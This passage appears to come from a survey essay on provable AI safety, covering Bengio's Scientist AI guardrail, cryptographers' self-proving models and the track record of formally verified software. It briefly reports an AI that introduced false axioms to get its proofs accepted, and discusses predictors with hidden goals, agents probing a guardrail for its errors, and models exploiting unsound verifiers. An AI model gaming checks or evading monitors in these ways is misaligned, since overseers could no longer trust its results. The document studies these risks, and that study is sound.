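To remove the other source of goals, developers must never reward a predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. They also may not choose between two saved versions based on which did better in use. They may use later records of what happened only as data for a new training run. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training.

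Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It gets two probabilities of harm from the predictor, one for releasing the answer and one for withholding it, and converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, the code withholds it.

This rule measures relative risk, so it can block a small increase in the chance of harm and allow a much larger one. If the limit is an increase of 0.5 in the log-odds, the rule blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.69, but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. A poorly trained predictor that answers 50% to every question would block nothing, because it never finds an increase. With a fixed limit, such as the reactor's 1%, the same predictor would block everything, which is a safer failure.

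### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. Before training, when the network's weights are random, some fraction of the predictors in each band is dangerous. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the most that training can multiply the fraction in any band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

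The proof is a few lines long. At every stage of training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, which nobody has done. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to 100 users who were well to begin with. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

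They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without something like independence, R could be far larger. A network uses the same learned features in every conversation, so if it has learned that warm, encouraging replies are harmless, it may misjudge all 10,000 for the same reason. If 1% of the predictors in some band share that mistake, R is at least 1%.

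Bengio and colleagues could answer that the training objective must include questions about safety, so such a predictor would score badly and belong to a worse band. That doesn't make R smaller, because R is the largest fraction in any band. A more detailed version of the theorem treats each band separately, so it can account for training that moves quickly through the bad bands. But it needs extra assumptions about the shape of each band, which the paper acknowledges could fail.

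The argument for a small C is better. If nothing in the objective depends on what the predictions cause, training does not specifically select for dangerous predictors. But it might still favour them for another property they share, such as simplicity, because a shared mistake is simpler than 10,000 separate ones.

### What the 2026 paper leaves out

Within its assumptions, the theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself steers events towards harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to fool the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. They also exclude the safety of an agent built around the predictor, though they propose guarding agents as one of its main uses.

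The theorem measures harm by the probabilities Bayes' rule would give, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a perfect predictor will rate it safe and still meet the theorem's standard for safety. Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that held up against a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

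The conclusion that a fully trained predictor is safe also depends on the assumption that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over its whole period of use. The rule for single answers doesn't ensure this. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is under the limit, and these increases add up. After 100 answers, the odds are about 148 times as high, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 has become about 1.5%. The paper suggests a total budget for risk as one solution and leaves the details for later.

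The argument for accuracy is also conditional. According to the summary of Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper proves a version of this claim, that with enough training the predictor is almost never confident where Bayes' rule would leave it unsure. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the right probabilities on the questions people ask, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

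### Hidden goals, concealed knowledge and self-fulfilling forecasts

Some critics worry that a system trained to predict well will develop the goal of making the world predictable, and will use its answers to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would happen only if training rewarded predictions for coming true after somebody acts on them, which their rule forbids.

They illustrate the idea with a point that moves one step left or right along a line. The published forecast affects its direction, because announcing a higher chance of a move right makes that move more likely. If nothing in the background knowledge distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. It can't steer the point to +5 from every starting position, since it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the point to 0, which is its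 own mirror image. So the symmetry rules out many hidden goals but not all. The symmetry is also a requirement they place on the training process, and an imperfectly trained predictor may not have it.

A model might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer solves part of it, because a hidden motive that helps to explain the data and can be put into words should appear among the intermediate statements. They concede that a network could also hold beliefs it can't express in words, and could use them to lie about safety. Their response is that such predictors are rare, which depends on the argument that C and R are small.

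The paper deals best with forecasts that change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 95% chance if it is higher, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be correct once published, so an AI with the goal of making the bank fail could publish 95% without lying. In Bengio's design, the predictor works out what each forecast would cause, and the separate code chooses among those that would be correct by a written rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. The choice still affects what happens to the bank, but people can inspect the rule.

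Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it. If drivers stay at home when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, the chance of a jam might be 10% after a forecast of 50% or more, and 80% after a lower one. The code would then choose the forecast with the smallest error, which is just under 50% and about 30 points too low.

### A learned estimate and a checked proof

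An untrusted AI can produce a Lean proof or a neural certificate, because a separate program checks it. Nothing comparable checks the Scientist AI's answers. Mathematicians can check the 2024 theorem, but it is about the weights that Bayes' rule would give, and a guardrail would use a neural network's estimates of those weights. If the network gives the sticking-valve theory a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.09, the theory falls below the cut, the worst remaining chance of an explosion is 0.001, and the guardrail lets the agent heat the reactor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the correct weights. The trusted base therefore includes the whole trained network, its data and how they were labelled.

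The guardrail's errors are also more dangerous when an agent is trying to get past it. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 different ones, at least one gets through about 63% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The agent can succeed more often if it learns where the guardrail's estimates are wrong. A correct proof checker, by contrast, rejects every false proof, however many the agent submits.

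*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent, and asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI guarding it were equally capable. One possible answer is that the agent is better at acting and the guard at predicting, but the guard would still have to understand everything the agent might do.

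*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block all of a language model's forbidden outputs and allow all the permitted ones only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy, so no guard can be perfect in general. This is not an objection to using risk estimates, since they don't guarantee perfect blocking. Although the Scientist AI's estimates would be uncertain, they could cover harms that nobody can formally specify, such as a chatbot's reply hurting a vulnerable person.

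### What LawZero has built

By November 2026 LawZero had published theory but had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The bandit simulation is still the main published test of the harm bound, and it used 1,024 theories and did not involve language. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-labelling system must do but doesn't provide a finished one.

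Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and by September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had provided C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

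The immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This is a sensible first step because an honest guardrail could be useful well before anyone trusts it to keep a superintelligent agent in check. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), called it a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and said the team was proposing experiments to test them.

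In one such experiment, researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding several would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none in 1,000 training runs would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also suggest retraining an existing language model on labelled data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. That would be cheaper than building a Scientist AI from scratch, and could show fairly soon whether distinguishing facts from claims works as they hope.

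Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that training for honesty requires changing only the objective and the way developers process the data. According to its host, Wiblin, Bengio also believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. This would answer the complaint that companies want agents, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover turning the predictor into one. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be so reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

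## The cryptographers' programme: models that prove their answers correct

No separate program checks the Scientist AI's estimates. Some cryptographers want models that prove to a simple program that each answer is correct, so the program doesn't have to trust the model. Cryptographers have studied how a weak checker can verify claims from a powerful and possibly dishonest machine since the 1980s.

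In August 2026 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hoping to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs and won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

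### How secrecy got a definition

Early cryptographers invented encryption schemes and patched them each time somebody broke them. In RESI's account, modern cryptography began when researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions.

"The enemy can't read the message" is too vague to prove, so in the 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security using a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives the encrypted form of one of them. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which message was encrypted.

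This definition rules out any public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same encrypted text. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a scheme, so the attacker could encrypt both candidates and see which one matched. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to include random choices. Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that did, and proved that breaking it would require solving a problem about whole numbers that experts believed was hard.

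RESI plans to follow the same pattern by defining safety goals, building mechanisms that achieve them under explicit assumptions, and proving that some goals are impossible. It also aims to find out whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan were already teaching this approach in early 2026. MIT CSAIL's *6.S976 / 18.S996 Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) describes their course as applying cryptography's "playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms" to machine learning.

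The history of encryption is good evidence that an exact definition can transform a field, but much weaker evidence that safety has an exact definition. The secrecy game involves only strings of bits and an attacker's guess, while a definition of safety would have to refer to people and the world they live in.

### Questioning a stronger prover

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a written proof to reading a book, because the reader can't ask a book questions. The comparison also applies to checking a Lean proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions that the prover can't predict.

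Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend always knows. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 right answers in a row would convince her that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself. The test only works if the friend can't see the coin, because otherwise he could answer correctly every time even if the balls were the same colour.

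The same trick works for computers. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 50 nodes have different structures, meaning that no renaming of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier can secretly pick one network, rename its nodes at random and ask the prover which network was picked. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly when the structures differ, but can only guess when they are the same. The obvious written proof would instead go through all 3 × 10^64 ways of matching the nodes.

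A verifier in an interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince it of a true claim.
- Soundness: if a claim is false, no prover can convince it with probability greater than s, a small number called the soundness error.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that soundness holds even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. A superintelligent AI would be no better than anyone else at guessing the coin toss.

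Most cryptography gives weaker guarantees. Digital signatures, which Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts rely on, are secure only if certain problems are too hard to solve, and AI is now helping people attack such problems. Pimpale (2026) argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky assumptions that AI-powered mathematics might break. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted findings, including a quantum attack, on some of the lattice problems behind newer encryption schemes.

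*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that this attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and that attacks with ordinary computers haven't improved. Goldwasser welcomes such work as a stress test, though she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The dispute matters for any RESI mechanism that uses encryption or signatures, but not for the soundness of interactive proofs, which doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about what is hard to compute.

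### A guarantee for each accepted answer

Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that score whether this answer is right. Asking for an explanation might not help, because the model might explain a wrong answer convincingly.

A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier. People write the verifier by hand for one kind of question and prove that it is sound. The model is β-self-proving if

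P(the verifier accepts the model's answer) ≥ β

for questions drawn at random from those the model is meant to handle. This is an average, so the model may often fail on unusual questions. But soundness covers every question, including one chosen by an adversary, and every wrong answer. If training goes badly, the user gets more rejections, but a wrong answer is still no more likely than s to pass.

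Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, which is different from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose s is 1% and a very bad model gets only 1 answer in 1,000 right. The verifier might accept that answer along with about 10 of the 999 wrong ones, so most accepted answers would be wrong. Repeating the check three times with fresh random questions reduces s to one in a million, so nearly all accepted answers would be right.

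### Greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The proof is the pair of numbers 1 and −1, because

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Since 53 divides both, the GCD is at least 53. The GCD also divides any sum of multiples of the two numbers, including this one, so it can't be more than 53. A wrong answer can't pass both checks, so the soundness error here is zero. A model that output 1 as the GCD, for example, would pass the division check but fail the sum check, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so can't equal 1.

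The proof is a single message, with no questions from the verifier, so the experiment tested whether a model can learn to produce proof certificates but not whether it can answer unpredictable questions.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, it imitates records of proofs that the verifier accepted. For GCDs, Euclid's algorithm supplies these records. A variant also shows the model some of the algorithm's intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model attempts its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. This method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes.

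| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the best method, the verifier would accept 960 answers in 1,000, all of them correct. It would reject the other 40, of which 26 are correct but lack a valid proof and 14 are wrong. The user can't tell which of the rejected answers are correct, but can ask again. The ordinary model gets 998 right, but the user can't tell which 2 are wrong. The self-proving model would therefore be the better choice when avoiding wrong answers matters more than always getting an answer.

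The feedback run took more than a month, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The models trained on those steps also proved their answers correct for some pairs that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy the start of Euclid's algorithm.

For harder problems, there may be no known efficient way to produce example proofs. Amit and colleagues suggest starting with the proof and building the question from it. To train a model to certify prime numbers, for example, one could multiply some small primes, such as 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, and add 1. The result, 43, is prime, and knowing the factors of 42 makes that easier to verify. However, the model may learn patterns specific to how the questions were constructed and do badly on other questions.

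"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" proves that transcript learning produces a self-proving model under certain conditions, but one of these, concavity, generally doesn't hold for neural networks. There is no such theorem yet for verifier feedback. Each kind of question also needs its own model, so the method is still far from producing a general assistant that can prove whatever it says.

Companies and researchers now widely train models on feedback from verifiers, usually under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". But Paradise (2026), a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out in the lecture *Self-Proving Models* that these verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". An unsound verifier can still make a model more capable, but it gives no guarantee, and the model may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, as Tan's models did with weak specifications.

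### Which questions have a verifier?

A theorem from 1990 shows that an efficient interactive verifier exists for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the prover may need a very long time. For a narrower range of computations, researchers have designed proofs in which the honest prover is efficient too.

| Question | How a verifier could check the answer |
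|---|---|
| What are the prime factors of this number? | Multiply them together and test that each is prime |
| Does this program meet its specification? | Run a proof checker on a Lean proof |
| Can White force a win in this chess position within 50 moves? | Question the prover, though an honest one might need an impossible amount of computing |
| Does this scan show a tumour? | No known way; labelled scans show only how often a model is right |
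| Is this plan safe for people? | No way until somebody specifies what "safe" means |

The last two questions are difficult for different reasons. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a tumour, so they can check a model's accuracy against correct answers. But nobody can write down the rule that connects the pixels to the tumour, and a sound verifier needs such a rule. For the plan, people may not even agree on what a correct answer would be.

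Engineers could replace the question about safety with a narrower one, such as whether a controller keeps a battery above 200 megawatt-hours in a given model of the grid. A verifier could exist for that narrower question, but people would still have to trust the grid model and the specification.

Developers can do without a written specification by training the verifier as well. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) do this in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, and note that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers. In the games in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A trained verifier could at least attempt the question about the plan. But developers could test it only against the provers they had, and a cleverer prover might find an argument that fools it, so this approach gives up the main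 attraction of an interactive proof.

A person could also be the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which people don't do. If the colour-blind woman misremembers one swap in ten, an honest friend has only a 12% chance of appearing to be right 20 times in a row. She can correct for this by allowing a few mistakes and playing more rounds, but it is much harder to correct for a friend who has learned to tell from her face whether she made a swap.

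### What the institute has produced

By early December 2026 RESI had a programme but had announced no research results, which is unsurprising for an institute a few months old. In mid-September RESI said on its website that it would choose the topics and leaders of its working groups "soon". The possible topics included verification, incentives, and cryptographic and legal mechanisms. The work on self-proving models predates the institute by two years and shouldn't count as its output.

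RESI asks on its website whether the approach is fast enough and answers, "It has to be". The founders plan to use AI agents throughout their research, including to test definitions and write and check proofs. AI will probably speed up the proofs a good deal, but, as with software specifications, people will still have to judge whether the definitions capture what was intended.

Paradise also lists a planned project with Bengio, Goldwasser and others on a proof system for an "AI Scientist", possibly with several provers. This might eventually provide the missing check on the Scientist AI's estimates. The researchers would first have to define what makes an estimate correct. The probability given by Bayes' rule is an obvious candidate, since it has a definite value once the theories and data are fixed. A verifier could then catch a predictor that misreported this probability, but it could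 not detect that the list of theories left out the true one.

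## How proved software has held up under attack and testing

None of the AI programmes has run long enough to show whether its proofs hold up when someone attacks the resulting system, but proofs about ordinary software have a longer record. Since the 2000s, researchers have proved an operating-system kernel, a compiler and several cryptographic libraries correct, and others have tried hard to break them.

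### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug there can undo every other protection on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how an Australian team proved the correctness of a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

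The kernel therefore never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and never lets a malformed request overwrite its memory. The proof makes no assumptions about how other programs behave, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

The proof covers about 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code. Klein and colleagues left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. They assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, and relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that manage the processor's caches. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code, and also proved that the kernel enforces access rights.

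Students using the kernel in projects and engineers adapting it to a second type of processor had already found 16 defects in its C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The finished proof had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into general tools and methods. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. ARIA's figure of 27 person-years is higher, but such totals depend on which work is counted. The research group Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 for design, documentation, programming and proof together.

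Changing the kernel afterwards could also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but it invalidated facts that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA's HACMS programme set out to protect vehicles against remote hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes attacks on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A professional red team first attacked the original vehicles. The team had six weeks, all the documents and the source code. It found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight.

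Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the new software ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised operator, and that it eventually acts on every proper message it receives. The red team had another six weeks with the complete source code and failed to break in.

The next test was harder and closer to what the AI programmes need. Engineers gave both vehicles a computer running seL4, which kept two compartments separate. One held the critical code, including all communication with the ground, and the other ran Linux and some unverified camera software. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. During a flight of the quadcopter, the team destroyed the camera software but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. A hostile AI inside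 Dalrymple's verified container would be in much the same position.

In the last phase the engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software if the vehicle tries to leave a permitted area. The helicopter stayed inside the area even when a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded malware or the camera came with malware installed.

The strength of the proofs varied. Engineers had proved that seL4 and the geofence met their full specifications. They had proved only general properties, such as memory safety, for most of the quadcopter's 80,000 lines of new code, and nobody had verified Linux or the camera software. The first phase of testing excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and proofs cannot prevent radio jamming.

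Before the rewrite, the testers had found serious weaknesses in every vehicle in six weeks. They failed to attack the new software successfully in the same amount of time, which is good evidence that it was much harder to attack, though it doesn't show that no attack exists.

### A verified compiler under random testing

The seL4 team at first had to trust their compiler, and ordinary compilers contain many bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing eleven of them with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler used for that version was probably at fault. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated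 others.

One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, whose developer, Xavier Leroy, had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, which reads the C code and wasn't covered by the proof. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The translated program returned false because CompCert had compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a huge positive number.

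Two more bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor doesn't have. The program that processes CompCert's output rejected them, so nobody would have run a faulty program.

In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no mistranslation in CompCert's proved stages. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in the middle stages, which optimise a program. CompCert had fewer opportunities for error because it attempts fewer optimisations, and its output runs about 12% slower than GCC's at a common setting. The fewer optimisations can explain some of the difference, but hardly a count of zero. Partly in response to the tests, Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end.

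### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Such systems have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines fail, which is notoriously difficult to program. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

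- Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server's developers had assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request. In reality a request can arrive in pieces, and the server then crashed.
- Two were in specifications. One specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicates, and the program still passed verification. If a bank relied on that version, a customer whose payment request arrived twice could pay twice.
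- Three were in the verification tools. One tool stopped reading the verifier's report after the line that counted errors, and so missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. When that happened, it accepted any program, however wrong.

The developers confirmed all the problems but disputed whether the missing requirement was a bug, since their definition of correctness had never included it. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

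Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none, although such mistakes are common in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

### Cryspen's libraries

The developers of those three systems had run their proofs. In February 2026, however, outsiders found that Cryspen, the verification company contributing to Signal Shot, had not checked some of the proofs it listed as complete. Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and had advertised it as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software.

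*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen defects in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unproved code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

A week after the first report, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the proofs cover only some of libcrux's modules and that the rest needs ordinary review and testing. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and that he would be very interested to hear of one.

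On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three bugs. Two were in the specification of an encryption algorithm, which had a wrong rounding constant and lacked a conversion step. The Rust code was right in both places, so a real attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed. The third was a false lemma (an intermediate statement in a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

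By default, Cryspen's build system set the checker to accept these parts without checking them, but Cryspen's status page listed them as fully verified.

A week later Symbolic Software reported an error that running every check would not have caught. To prove that code using special processor instructions is correct, engineers first have to describe what the instructions do. Cryspen's definition of multiplication ignored the second number and squared the first, so 3 × 0 came out as 9. Its engineers had also assumed, without proof, several facts about multiplication, including that any number times zero is zero. These assumptions contradict the definition, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct.

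Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) acknowledges that this contradiction didn't affect running software, because the processor itself multiplies correctly. The automatic solver never expanded the definition, so the error may not have led it to accept any wrong programs. But an AI trying to get its proofs accepted would have a strong reason to look for such a contradiction. The AI that rebuilt the dalek library's proof had already relied on false axioms it had introduced itself.

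Bhargavan's statement was roughly right about the running code, since none of the four errors made it compute a wrong answer. But a customer who read "verified" on the status page would reasonably have believed that somebody had run the check. Symbolic Software has a commercial interest, because it sells security reviews and has since released a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries, but anyone can compare its findings with the public code.

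Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted the fixes four days later. Cryspen started rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely, and in March it fixed two later findings and credited the discoverer. The blog flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories".

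### The cost of a proof per line

The seL4 team proved about 1.7 lines of C per person per day, assuming 220 working days a year, or 3.1 if only the 11 person-years specific to seL4 are counted. Assuming a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost between $290 and $530 a line, while designing and writing the code cost about $50 a line. Other projects were cheaper. Fisher and colleagues list a verified hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) whose 2,000 lines of code took one person-year, or about $100 a line on the same assumption.

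AI has reduced these costs a great deal, though nobody has measured the change on the same program under the same conditions. Ilya Sergey's AI-assisted proof about the Move language grew by about 1,400 lines a day, while the seL4 team averaged about 45. Microsoft's SymCrypt library has about 14 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, Sergey's pace would cover about 100 lines of code a day, for roughly $9 a line plus the cost of the AI. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two projects.

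AI explains only part of the difference. The Lean FRO estimate for Sergey's job without AI implies that AI made it only four or five times as fast. The rest presumably comes from better proof tools and from kernels being unusually hard to verify.

"We are verifying code faster than we can write it," Son Ho says of the SymCrypt team's work, in a quotation on the Lean FRO's slides. Microsoft says its engineers write ordinary Rust, including separate versions for different processors, without changing it to suit the proofs. AI agents write the proofs and repair them when the code changes. Work of this kind once took the seL4 team a person-year for a single feature. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that uses two commercial AI provers. In both cases, Lean checks the finished proofs.

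People still have to write the specifications, or at least review them. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, less than 2% of the effort that went into the proof. If AI did all the proving, those four person-months would be most of the remaining human work.

SymCrypt also has a trusted base. Its engineers review small models of the special processor instructions by hand, and Cryspen's multiplication error was in a model of this kind. Some customers need C instead of Rust, so Microsoft plans to generate it with a compiler called Eurydice, which those customers will also have to trust. Cryspen's programmers had already rearranged part of libcrux to avoid a bug in Eurydice. To make such assumptions easier to notice, Microsoft generates a page for each proved function that lists what the theorem requires, what it guarantees and which models it relies on.

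### Errors move to the trusted base

The three investigations found these faults, leaving aside a handful of crashes in CompCert:

| | Unproved code | Specifications, models and unchecked assumptions | Tools | Code with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cryspen's libraries | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All 37 faults were in the trusted base or in code that nobody had tried to prove. The zeros in the last column are most informative in the first two rows, because Csmith's programs ran through every stage of CompCert, and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the proved protocols.

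Code with a checked proof can still be wrong if its specification is wrong. Bhargavan reports that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, twice found errors in its specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproved connecting code, which makes up about 1,800 of the library's 135,000 lines.

This is a big improvement for defenders, because reviewers can concentrate on a small part of the system, but attackers can concentrate on the same part. Faults there can be serious. The distributed systems were designed mainly to keep working when something fails, yet most of the bugs in their connecting layers crashed servers or made them hang.

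Testing works well on these parts. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the boundary between proved and unproved components, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for specifying who may access what, prove properties of a model written in Lean. According to de Moura, they run about 100 million random tests every night to compare the model with the Rust program that customers use.

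They can run so many tests because each takes a few millionths of a second and a failure harms nobody. Engineers can't test a model of a power grid against the real grid this way, because each trial would take minutes or hours and the most important ones would cause blackouts.

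## How the programmes differ and what each guarantee rests on

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert concern software, which people can describe completely. The AI programmes also aim for guarantees about chips, plans, answers and estimates of harm, so they have to rely on different things. Even so, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bengio, Dalrymple, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, realised how similar their research plans were. The following May they published a joint paper with 13 others, including Omohundro.

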